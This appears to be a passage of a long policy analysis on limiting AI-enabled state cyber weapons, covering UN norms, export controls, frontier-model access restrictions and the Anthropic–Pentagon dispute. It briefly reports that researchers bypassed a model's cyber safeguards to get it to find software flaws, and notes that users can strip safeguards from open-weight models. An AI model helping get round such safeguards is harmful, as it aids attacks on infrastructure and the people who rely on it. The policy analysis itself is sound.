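As CircleID's *Internet Governance Outlook 2026* recounts, a UN group of governmental experts proposed eleven norms in 2015. The experts came from twenty countries, including every nuclear-armed state except India and North Korea. In December 2015 the General Assembly called on all members to be guided by their report. Under the norms, states should:

- cooperate to make cyberspace more stable and to prevent harmful practices;
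- consider all the relevant information about an incident, including how difficult attribution is;
- not knowingly allow others to use their territory for internationally wrongful cyber operations;
- help each other against criminal and terrorist uses of technology;
- respect human rights online, including privacy;
- not conduct or knowingly support an operation that violates their legal obligations and intentionally damages critical infrastructure, or otherwise stops it serving the public;
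- protect their own critical infrastructure;
- respond to requests for help from a state whose critical infrastructure is under attack, and to requests to stop attacks coming from their own territory;
- take reasonable steps to keep supply chains secure, and try to prevent the spread of malicious tools and hidden functions;
- encourage responsible reporting of vulnerabilities and share information on remedies;
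- not harm another state's authorised emergency response teams, or use their own teams for malicious activity abroad.

None of these norms forbids states to build or hold cyber weapons, with or without AI. The norms that would mainly apply to an AI-enabled weapons programme are those on critical infrastructure, response teams, vulnerabilities and supply chains. The norm on territory would also apply if the government worked through criminals or private companies.

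The critical infrastructure norm covers operations against targets such as power grids and hospitals only when they already violate a state's legal obligations. According to the 2015 report, norms are not meant to prohibit anything international law permits, so a government that reads the law narrowly can read the norm just as narrowly. The norm also refers to activity that "intentionally" damages infrastructure. If an AI agent shuts down a hospital that no officer selected, the government can say it never meant to damage it. The norm probably also excludes access that a state has gained to a grid but not used, since the grid still serves the public.

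The norm on emergency response teams is clearer because it protects their systems without reference to what the law otherwise requires. These technical teams help a country's organisations detect and recover from attacks, so an AI agent instructed to stay hidden might have good reason to disable their monitoring. But a country has few authorised teams, so a government could give its agent a list of their networks and forbid it to touch them, which would be much harder to do for every hospital.

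Under the norm, governments should encourage the reporting of vulnerabilities, but it does not clearly oblige them to report flaws that their own agencies find. The American procedure for keeping some flaws secret is compatible with this wording. The Chinese rules that make companies report flaws to the government are arguably compatible too, although giving flaws to a state that can exploit them may defeat the norm's purpose. AI makes this gap more serious because an agency with a frontier model could find far more flaws than its staff used to, and keep as many secret as it liked.

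The supply chain norm would apply to an agent that put malicious code into software used by thousands of companies, as NotPetya's makers did through a program's updates. The norm also covers the spread of hacking tools. France and Britain have since taken up that problem in the Pall Mall Process, a voluntary initiative on commercial spyware and similar products.

### From expert groups to the Global Mechanism

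Russia first brought the subject to the UN in 1998. Small groups of government experts met in six rounds from 2004. In 2013 they agreed that international law applies in cyberspace, and in 2015 they produced the norms. The next group failed in 2017, largely because its members disagreed about self-defence, countermeasures and the law of war. In 2018 the General Assembly set up two rival processes: another expert group, which the United States favoured, and a working group open to every UN member state, which Russia had proposed. Both endorsed the norms in their 2021 reports.

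A second open working group ran from 2021 to July 2025. EU Cyber Direct's *A new era in cyber diplomacy* notes that the group's final report repeated the eleven norms and listed the malicious use of AI among the threats to states. The group's largest achievement was agreeing to replace temporary groups with a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism.

The forum runs in five-year cycles, with a plenary in each of the first four years and a review conference in the fifth. Two thematic groups do more detailed work between these meetings. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* points out that the forum decides by consensus, which in practice gives every state a veto. The working group's members had compromised under pressure from an approaching deadline, which a permanent forum does not have. According to Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security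 discusses procedures, debates co-facilitator appointments*, the organisational session in March 2026 ended without agreement on an agenda or on who should lead the thematic groups.

### The July 2026 session

The first substantive session took place in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026, under Egriselda López of El Salvador. Delegates adopted the agendas for 2026 and 2027 and spent most of the week on statements.

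Delegations often raised AI. In the UN's automatic transcript of the first day, *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), the EU reported that attackers use new AI models to exploit zero-day vulnerabilities almost as soon as they discover them. Algeria feared that a few countries would keep the best AI-enabled capabilities while others lacked the means to defend themselves, turning the digital divide into a "security divide". In the second day's transcript, the Netherlands warned that AI agents were making these threats develop faster.

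Türkiye made the most specific proposal. It suggested voluntary norms and safeguards for developing and releasing high-capacity AI models, and limits on access to their most sensitive capabilities. It also wanted governments to share risk assessments and information about AI-enabled incidents. These measures would apply to the models a state might use to build a weapon, whereas the 2015 norms mostly concern operations. New Zealand wanted the forum to study what AI means for cybersecurity and leave AI governance to other UN bodies. Under that division, attack agents built by states could go unaddressed by both the forum and the other bodies.

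Some of the sharpest criticism concerned the military use of AI. According to Kommersant's *Всемирный механизм в действии*, China's representative accused an unnamed country of building AI into its strategy for offensive cyber operations, bringing large technology companies into those operations, and speaking openly of using cyber capabilities to destroy other countries' critical infrastructure. Kommersant took him to mean the United States. Russia complained about technology companies that work for armies and intelligence services, and about governments that announce a move from defence to offence. The American representative promised to name countries that threaten cyberspace and began with Iran. Iran accused the United States and Israel of more than 100 cyberattacks a day on its infrastructure during their attack in February 2026. This was the right forum for these complaints, but each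 government described only its opponents' weapons.

China also presented a position paper on the governance of cyberspace in the age of AI. According to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, the paper asserts every state's right to choose its own path for developing AI, and its own AI technologies, products and services, without pressure to take sides. Many developing countries have reason to like this because they want access to both Chinese and American technology. But a principle that lets each state develop AI as it chooses is an awkward basis for limiting what its military develops.

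States disagreed over which outside experts could attend. Hakmeh and Kaspar (2026), in *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules*, report that governments blocked 50 of the 92 non-governmental organisations that applied, and that Russia alone objected to 43. Any state can block an applicant without giving a reason. Hakmeh and Kaspar have a stake in this because their own organisations were among the 50. According to Kommersant, Russia's view is that some of the applicants had made politicised assessments. European states blocked some Russian applicants too. Estonia objected to the security company Positive Technologies, and the EU told the session that the company supported Russian cyber operations.

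The exclusions weaken the norms because security companies and researchers discover many of the intrusions that governments later condemn, and the UN has no inspectors to replace them. The blocked organisations can still send written contributions, and the thematic groups may hear outside experts, but those groups cannot make decisions by themselves. Their first meetings were due on 7–11 December 2026. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* lists the first group's subject as emerging threats and technological developments that affect critical infrastructure, with Australia and Egypt leading the discussion. That subject could include AI agents if the states that build them agree to discuss them.

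### Would a binding treaty be better?

Russia has for years promoted the idea of a treaty, the UN Convention on International Information Security. *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), by the Russian information security association NAIIS, describes developing new binding obligations as the Mechanism's most important function. The association wants these obligations to reflect that idea. Most Western governments, led by the United States, want any new norms to stay voluntary.

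There is a reasonable case for Russia's position. A government that breaks a voluntary norm owes its victim nothing for breaking it, but if it broke a treaty, the victim could take countermeasures. A treaty could also define terms that the norms leave vague. Many countries without large cyber forces would welcome clearer duties for countries that have them.

Western governments object to a new treaty because they think existing law already covers most of the conduct in question, and they fear that states could treat that law as unsettled during years of negotiations. They also distrust the term "information security". A code of conduct that Russia and China proposed in 2011 covered political content as well as attacks on computers. In July, France said that those who promote an alternative treaty were the first to violate the UN Charter.

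The argument resumed in October 2026 in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. The Senegalese news site PressAfrik reports that Russia submitted a draft resolution favouring a binding treaty based on national sovereignty. France called Russia's conduct incompatible with the principles it defends there. Ukraine said Russia was trying to control the Global Mechanism from outside because it could not do so from inside. Australia supported the critics, and Iran's response was milder. Russia called the accusations baseless and its text neutral.

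Russia's record on military AI gives some reason to doubt how far it would accept limits. In December 2025 the General Assembly voted 167 to 5 for informal talks on AI in the military domain. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists Russia and the United States among the five against. In November 2026 another committee passed a Russian resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) reports that the text explicitly excludes military uses. Russia may want to negotiate on cyber weapons and AI separately, but it is hard to see how a cyber treaty could now avoid AI.

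The United States objects to the forum itself. It supported the resolution on military AI in 2024 and opposed it a year later. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* quotes the US complaint that the text might lead to "centralised control over a critical technology" and over American troops. Anews' *US ‘totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence’* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected any "globalist scheme of control of superintelligence" when he addressed the Security Council in September 2026. The Trump administration uses "superintelligence" to mean advanced AI. In October, according to PressAfrik, American diplomats told the First Committee that the UN was not the right place to discuss military "superintelligence". These objections do not rule out agreements elsewhere, and the United States and China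 announced a channel for AI incidents in September.

For nuclear-armed states, the choice between binding and voluntary rules may matter less than the dispute suggests. A treaty would give a victim more legal options but no better way to force Russia or China to comply. The wording might matter more, because a voluntary promise that covered planted access would restrict a state's plans more than a binding version of the current critical infrastructure norm.

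### Carrying the norms over to military AI

The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, has begun to ask whether the cyber norms could serve as a model for military AI. *From Cyberspace to AI* (Lopez Conte, 2026) examines lessons from the cyber talks, with attention to cooperation, accountability and confidence building.

Some existing norms would extend easily to AI. A state could promise to share information about AI incidents, much as it now does about attacks on infrastructure, and the directory of contacts could include officials who understand military AI. Norms that depend on intention would need new wording. EU Cyber Direct notes that AI brings kinds of autonomy that norms written for human-directed conduct do not easily cover. A norm for AI agents might require a government to test an agent before releasing it, limit which networks it can reach, and keep a way to stop it. Outsiders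 would have more trouble checking these safeguards than seeing the effects of an attack, such as a hospital losing its computers.

ETV Bharat's *New UN Initiative Will Aim To Tackle The Military Uses Of AI* (2026) reports that the institute's new centre on AI and security received money from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. It is also drafting voluntary guidelines for companies that develop military AI. Funding research commits a government to very little, and these five have so far found it easier to fund a common discussion than to agree on a rule.

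### The Obama–Xi agreement of 2015

The best evidence that a voluntary promise can change a state's behavior in cyberspace is an agreement the United States and China made outside the UN. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the hacking of trade secrets to help its own companies. They did not promise to stop spying for military or political reasons. The United States gave up little, since it said it did not steal secrets for American companies. China also denied stealing secrets for its companies, but American officials and security firms had accused it of doing so on a very large scale.

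Intrusions then seemed to fall steeply. In June 2016 the security firm FireEye reported on 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for the Chinese state, and found that their successful intrusions had dropped by about 90 percent in two years.

However, the decline had started in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. That May, American prosecutors had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking companies, which may have made their superiors more cautious. Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and fighting corruption, and had his own reasons to stop officers from hacking for private profit. Some of the work moved from the military to the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers were more careful. FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected, so part of the decline may reflect hackers hiding better.

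In the weeks before Xi's visit, American officials told journalists that they were preparing sanctions against Chinese companies that had profited from stolen secrets. Xi may have made the agreement mainly to avoid them. The agreement still gave both governments a way out of the dispute and showed Chinese agencies which kind of hacking might bring the threat back. But the norm shouldn't be credited with an effect that the threat of sanctions might have had alone.

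The restraint did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said that China had gone well beyond the agreement's bounds. The next month the United States charged two Chinese hackers with stealing from companies around the world in association with the Ministry of State Security. By then the two countries were in a trade war, and China had less to lose from new American penalties because it already faced tariffs imposed for other reasons. The timing fits the view that China kept the promise as long as it benefited from doing so, although nobody outside the Chinese government can confirm this.

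Britain supported the American accusation and said the hacking broke promises China had made in 2015 to Britain and to the G20, the group of large economies. Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand and other countries also criticised the campaign. Without the earlier promises, these governments could still have called the thefts harmful, but China could have answered that espionage is normal and that international law does not forbid it.

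### Volt Typhoon and the limits of the UN norms

The UN norms had a bad start. The General Assembly endorsed them on 23 December 2015, the same day hackers caused the blackout in Ukraine, and the NotPetya attack followed eighteen months later.

Volt Typhoon is a better test of peacetime restraint, because China was not at war with the United States. The American agencies say the group entered or stayed in infrastructure networks well after China accepted the norms. If the agencies are right about its purpose, the norm on critical infrastructure did not stop China from preparing to disrupt water and electricity in a crisis.

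China denies the operation and could also argue that access does not breach the norm if it disrupts nothing. The United States might want to keep that argument available too. The New York Times reported in 2019 that American forces had placed malware in Russia's power grid, a story that Donald Trump called untrue. If the reports about both countries are accurate, neither was giving up access it expected to need in a war.

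Differences between the two Chinese cases help explain why the commercial promise worked better, at least for a while. Stolen trade secrets make companies richer, but access to an enemy's power grid might affect the outcome of a war over Taiwan, so China would demand much more in return for giving up that access. The Obama–Xi agreement also involved only two governments and defined one forbidden activity fairly precisely, and the United States had a penalty ready. The UN norms describe many activities loosely, and no particular penalty follows from breaking them.

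### Do norms restrain anyone?

Defenders of the norms argue that a voluntary rule gives governments more to lose by breaking it, though they do not usually claim that it can stop a determined government. A government that has publicly accepted a norm cannot easily admit to violating it, and its critics can agree on an accusation more quickly because they share a standard. ICT4Peace (2026) sees the Global Mechanism partly as a place to call out violations. A week after the EU and Britain imposed sanctions on nine people and four organisations from Russia, the EU told the Mechanism's July session that Russia's use of proxies broke the norms on territory and critical infrastructure. Russia called the charges fabricated.

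Russia's denial of NotPetya and China's denial of Volt Typhoon seem to support the argument about admissions, but states also deny secret operations for other reasons, such as avoiding retaliation or protecting their methods. The United States and Israel have never acknowledged Stuxnet, which predates the norms. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that, at a private meeting, Chinese officials had indirectly linked the Volt Typhoon intrusions to American support for Taiwan, and that the Americans present took this as an admission and a warning. If that account is right, a government can use an operation as a private threat while still denying it publicly.

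Sceptics argue that because states write norms by consensus, each can remove whatever would restrict its own plans, so the list contains only what states were prepared to do anyway. The text of the critical infrastructure norm fits this account well. CircleID's commentary on the Global Mechanism goes further, claiming that state behaviour "has not meaningfully changed" despite decades of agreed documents. That claim is too sweeping because it ignores the fall in Chinese commercial hacking, to which the 2015 promise may have contributed. The commentary's main example, the failure of Southeast Asian governments to close fraud compounds, also provides little evidence about how nuclear-armed states use cyber weapons.

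A norm that only records existing restraint can still have some value, because governments change. A military lawyer who wants to stop an attack on a foreign response team has a stronger argument if the country has already promised the UN not to carry out such attacks. These arguments happen in secret, so there is very little evidence of how often they succeed.

Premise 4 is therefore nearly right about the UN norms but too strong about voluntary promises in general. A nuclear-armed state may keep a narrow promise for a few years if it can see what it would lose by breaking the promise and the other side can tell when it has done so. AI makes cyberattacks harder to attribute, so the other side may not be able to tell, and an accuser without proof will struggle to gather allies or justify a penalty.

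## Controls on exports, suppliers and access to AI models

A government that doubts a rival's promises can try to keep the rival from getting what it needs to build cyber weapons. The government can refuse export licences for exploits and hacking tools, and either it or the company that makes an AI model can restrict access to the model. According to the second half of premise 4, these controls do not restrain the states that matter.

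Supply controls affect states that buy cyber weapons more than states that make them. The FinSpy spyware in the Bahraini dissidents' case came from a business with offices in Germany and Britain, so European governments had a chance to stop the sale. The United States, China and Russia employ people to write exploits, and the United States and China also have leading AI companies on their territory. A foreign refusal to supply these states would do little to hinder them. Supply controls could therefore slow the spread of cyber weapons to other states and to criminals without affecting the largest arsenals.

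### Wassenaar and intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states that keeps common lists of weapons and of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Members agree to control exports of listed items, but the Arrangement is not a treaty, and each government decides which sales to license. In December 2013 the members added tools connected with "intrusion software" to the lists. They defined this as software that avoids detection or defeats a computer's protections, and that also takes data, changes data or makes a program follow outside instructions.

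The entry covers systems and software specially designed to create, deliver or operate intrusion software, and the technology for developing intrusion software, but not the intrusion software itself. A spyware company therefore needs a licence to export its control console, but a dissident who carries an infected phone across a border does not break export law.

Security researchers objected that the description also fitted much of their own work. Researchers often prove that a flaw is real by writing code that gets past a program's protections and sending it to the software's maker, who may be in another country. In May 2015, the US Commerce Department proposed rules to apply the entry and received hundreds of comments. Many commenters warned that people might need a licence to report a flaw or to discuss an attack with a foreign colleague. Delay is especially harmful in this field because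 the flaw stays open while officials consider the licence application. HP withdrew from sponsoring a hacking contest in Japan that year because of the legal uncertainty.

The United States dropped its draft and renegotiated with the other members. In December 2017 they exempted technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response", and narrowed the controls on software. American rules took effect only in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. If controls on AI took as long, many generations of models would be released before they took effect.

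Licensing has still hurt some sellers. Italy revoked the general export licence of the spyware company Hacking Team in 2016, after leaked emails revealed its customers. In 2023 prosecutors in Munich charged four former managers of the FinFisher group, which made FinSpy, with selling spyware to Turkey without a licence. The group had already gone out of business. FinFisher's customers could look for another supplier, but they had lost one that knew their systems.

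None of this affects a cyber command that makes its own tools, which would at most need a licence from its own government. Russia, the United States, Britain, France and India all belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement. Russia accepted the 2013 entry, but that entry covers only exports, so it did nothing to prevent NotPetya. Russia's membership matters more for future rules, because members change the lists by consensus and Russia can block any addition. Western governments have already agreed some controls outside the Arrangement, including on quantum computers. China is not a member, so it could ignore a new entry on AI agents even if Russia accepted one.

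The existing Wassenaar control lists probably cover an AI agent specially designed to write exploits, but probably not a general-purpose model that can do the same thing, because its makers designed it for many other purposes too. The lists also exempt software in the public domain, so an anonymous developer can publish a free attack framework such as ARTEX, and an intelligence service can download it, without either needing a licence under Wassenaar.

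### The Pall Mall Process

Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in London in February 2024 to deal with commercial hacking, including spyware, exploits for sale and hackers for hire. It covers buyers as well as sellers. In Paris in April 2025, participating governments produced a voluntary code of practice for states, and more than twenty soon endorsed it.

The code accepts that police and intelligence services have legitimate reasons to buy these tools. It asks governments to put use of the tools under law and independent oversight, to control exports, and to consider a seller's record before buying from it. Considering sellers' records is meant to make companies more careful about their customers, because they could otherwise lose contracts with rich governments. The code also encourages procedures for deciding when to disclose flaws.

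France, Britain, Germany, Italy and Japan endorsed the code. So did Greece, Hungary and Poland, whose governments had all faced scandals over spyware at home. The United States was not in the first group but said later that month that it planned to join. Russia, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel did not sign. Israel's absence may be the most serious because several leading spyware companies started there, including NSO Group, the maker of Pegasus.

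There is little evidence yet of the code's effects, but American pressure gives a rough idea of what buyers can achieve. In November 2021 the United States restricted exports of American technology to NSO, and in March 2023 it barred its own agencies from using commercial spyware that posed certain security or human rights risks. NSO lost business but survived. The code does not cover tools that governments write for themselves, so Britain and France can follow it without giving up any that their own cyber forces have built.

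### EternalBlue and WannaCry

The best-known leak of a state's cyber weapons came from a theft rather than a sale. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing the NSA's hacking tools. Nobody has publicly established who they were or how they got the tools. They released the EternalBlue exploit on 14 April 2017, and on 12 May a worm called WannaCry began using it to spread. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and led England's health service to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments.

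The American and British governments blamed North Korea. If they are right, one of the world's most heavily sanctioned states got a first-rate exploit from its main adversary for free. No export rule or code for commercial sellers would have prevented this. The United States could have prevented it by guarding the exploit better or by telling Microsoft about the flaw years earlier. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process is supposed to examine whether to disclose such flaws.

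A state can also lose control of a weapon by using it. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese group began using versions of NSA tools in March 2016, months before the Shadow Brokers appeared. Symantec thought the group might have reconstructed them from traces of an American attack.

Theft of an AI system from a state's stockpile could do more harm than theft of an exploit such as EternalBlue, which lost much of its value as people installed Microsoft's patch. A stolen model could go on finding new flaws after the old ones were fixed, and would lose value more slowly, as defenders got better models of their own. The thief would need computers to run it but would avoid the much larger cost of training it. A government that keeps a copy of a frontier model that has no safeguards therefore has a strong reason to protect it from theft, whatever it thinks of arms control.

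### Who may use Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because it could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. Instead, through Project Glasswing, it gave access to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable model. *When AI Agents Attack*, a paper from the think tank Carnegie Europe (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026), lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the first members.

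By early June the programme had grown to roughly 200 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*. Wider access helps more defenders, but it also gives attackers more employee accounts to try to steal.

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners, while Fable 5 had strong safeguards against cyberattacks and was open to anyone. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards strong enough to release this kind of model publicly. For most people, Anthropic had now replaced the restriction on access with limits on what they could ask the model to do.

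### The directive of June 2026

Three days after the release, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic by letter to deny all foreign nationals access to both models, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees and, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026), citizens of allied countries. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of American export controls against a specific frontier model.

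The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic had an interest in restoring access to its model, and its account would be easier to judge if the government had published its own evidence. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions a possible fear that a China-linked group would use the technique to reach Mythos, but that explanation comes from anonymous sources.

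The legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of export. The letter cited a regulation about military intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, although the order applied to foreigners from every country. It also cited a power in the Export Control Reform Act to set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

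Neither provision settles whether a conversation with a model is an export. Under American rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's country, but only if the technology is released to them. Someone who types a question to Fable 5 gets an answer, not the model's weights (its trained parameters). The Commerce Department could reply that a foreign company might use many thousands of answers to train an imitation (distillation). The essay argues that this reply is unconvincing, because the same rules do not treat giving a foreigner a finished program as a deemed export, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

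A rule on the model weights themselves would have had a firmer basis. The Biden administration issued one in January 2025 as part of a wider framework on AI exports, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would rescind it. So a year later, officials had to stretch a regulation written for other purposes.

The Commerce Department allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted all the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order, but no court is known to have decided whether access to the model was an export. According to The Next Web, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity. Anthropic also trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but refuses harmless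 requests more often.

The directive was a fast but crude way to limit spread. Within hours, it took a model away from hundreds of millions of people, including foreign defenders who might have used it to repair their systems. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein called it a "standardless export letter". Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises his broader complaint that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent law on when to use it. Anthropic says governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process based on technical facts.

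The directive did not limit the American government's own use of either model, and the government may have gained more access. Anthropic promised to show it important new models earlier, give it computing power for tests, and have company engineers work alongside its evaluators. Testing a model is different from using it in an attack, and outside evaluation is valuable for safety, but a foreign government cannot confirm that what the testers learn stays with them.

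Csernatoni and Pawlak conclude that one government's order can end Europeans' access to American models overnight. They recommend that Europe reduce its dependence and build its own safeguards. That is sensible advice for each country, but if many follow it, more states will have models that no foreign supplier can withdraw.

### When a company refuses its own government

A company may be able to restrain its own state if the state needs its product. The Defense Department tested this in February 2026, when it demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's Claude under a $200 million contract. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, the department wanted the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

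Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced that Anthropic was a "supply-chain risk", a label that keeps a company's products out of defence work. Csernatoni and Pawlak report that OpenAI received a military contract within hours. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said its agreement also limited domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, so the department may have objected less to the limits than to a supplier deciding how to enforce them.

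Two courts have reached different results, partly because the department made the two designations under different laws. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was unlawful retaliation against the company, according to Kelley (2026) in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* says the second designation stays in force regardless of the California ruling.

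The Washington judges accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) also quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon reasonably feared the company might alter Claude to stop it from performing national security tasks. The ruling lets the Pentagon bar its contractors from using Claude on its work but does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

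Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing on 13 October, and the government opposed the petition on 18 November. Seventeen former national security officials have also asked the full court to reconsider. They argue that the department announced its decision first and found reasons later, and that no company can promise to build safe products if any safeguard the department dislikes could get it blacklisted. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive since 2018.

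The dispute has limited relevance to cyber weapons. Neither of Anthropic's two restrictions banned cyberattacks, and an agent that shuts down a power grid is not clearly a fully autonomous weapon, meaning one that kills without human approval. There is no public example of an American AI company refusing to help its government with offensive cyber operations. The former officials even cite the Pentagon's continuing interest in Mythos, which has advanced cyber capabilities, as a reason not to exclude Anthropic.

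Even a clear refusal would work only if other suppliers also refused. The United States has several companies near the frontier, and each can see from the designation what might happen if it refused. A refusal might have more effect if only one company could provide a specialised model, or if engineers at several companies objected at once. Chinese companies are less able to refuse, because a 2017 law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work.

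Under the American designation, the government punished Anthropic by refusing to buy from it, so the company could still keep its limits if it was willing to lose the customer. That lets the company avoid work it objects to, but does less to protect a foreign hospital from a cyberattack.

### How long a restriction lasts

Restrictions on a closed model become much less effective once someone releases an open-weight model with similar abilities. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 paper from the UK AI Security Institute, estimated that leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, a narrower gap than the institute had measured in 2025.

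The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks that test particular skills. The Chinese model GLM-5.2, from June 2026, roughly matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February, on these tasks. The higher figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI trusts the second comparison less because it has few such simulations. It also made no special effort to maximise the open models' performance, so the real gap could be slightly smaller.

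A more serious limit is that the estimate shows only how quickly open models caught up with the frontier of early 2026. AISI warns that it does not predict when they will match the much larger jump that came with Mythos Preview that April.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports on a later test by AISI and its American counterpart. Kimi K3, another Chinese model, completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in "The Last Ones" and finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. Mythos Preview had finished it three times in its first test. On a separate set of 41 browser flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the leading American models did so in 20 cases. Open models therefore seem to be catching up faster at moving through a weakly defended network than at writing the most difficult exploits.

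Publishing a model's weights is also irreversible. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in an evening, but nobody can recall downloaded copies of an open model or stop users from removing its safeguards. AISI found that safeguards hardly interfered with its tests of the open models. Price is not a great obstacle either. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 with the older closed models.

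A delay of a few months is useful if defenders use it to fix flaws. Software makers can often repair a flaw within weeks of learning about it, but their customers take longer to install the repair. WannaCry and NotPetya both spread to many computers that lacked a patch Microsoft had already released. Industrial equipment can take much longer to update because an operator may have to stop production first. A restricted release therefore protects browsers and phones, which update themselves, better than it protects the water utilities and power companies that states are most likely to threaten.

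Limits on chips might lengthen the delay, but they have not been stable. Gupta and Reddie note that Chinese companies trained DeepSeek-R1 and other strong models on chips that complied with American export rules. In December 2025 the Trump administration approved sales of more powerful H200 chips to selected Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. Gupta and Reddie argue that officials had never defined the harm they wanted to prevent, which made it easy to trade security limits for commercial advantage.

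Russia is the most interesting test of premise 4 because it has a large nuclear arsenal and skilled hackers but no frontier AI company. Csernatoni and Pawlak recount Google's finding that APT28, a Russian state group, used an open model against Ukrainian targets in 2025. The group reached the model through the American company Hugging Face, which could have cut off its account. But a group with its own computers could run such a model without any supplier. Controls on closed models may keep Russia some months behind the United States in the AI models it can use, without taking away anything its hackers could already do. They constrain the United States and China even less, because those governments can turn to companies at home.

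## How far the comparison with nuclear, chemical and biological treaties holds

Supply controls do little to restrain states that make their own cyber weapons, so the remaining option is a treaty in which those states agree to limit themselves. According to premise 5, such a treaty would fail because nobody could verify it. Experts once had similar doubts about nuclear weapons, yet the United States and Russia checked each other's missiles for decades. Other treaties have banned chemical and biological weapons, though only the chemical weapons ban has inspectors. Together, these treaties give a fairly good idea of the conditions needed to limit a weapon, and most of those conditions are missing for cyber weapons.

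### What a workable treaty has needed

No higher authority enforces arms treaties between states. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) explains that states rely on reciprocity instead, so one that cheats can expect the others to start building the weapon too. This threat only works if the others find out about the cheating, which is why most of the conditions for a successful treaty concern information.

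The parties to a treaty first have to agree on what they are limiting. This is difficult for software, and the European Leadership Network's *Cyber arms control* (2020) says the word "cyber" often adds to the confusion. The parties also need something to count or observe, such as missiles or tonnes of nerve gas. They must be able to detect cheating early enough to respond, which is easier with a battleship than with a weapon that takes a week to make. Inspections must not reveal too much about a state's other forces.

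Both sides must also want a deal, though not necessarily for the same reason. John Maurer, in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), distinguishes three aims (disarmament, stability and advantage) and finds that governments have often pursued several at once. A state may therefore sign partly because it expects the limits to hurt its rival more than itself. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that this willingness must come before any serious work on verification, and that there is little of it today.

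### Four treaties

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom) and forbids every other member to acquire nuclear weapons. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) measure the other members' nuclear material. They treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and aim to notice within a month if that much separated plutonium goes missing. They can do this because every bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and making either takes a large plant.

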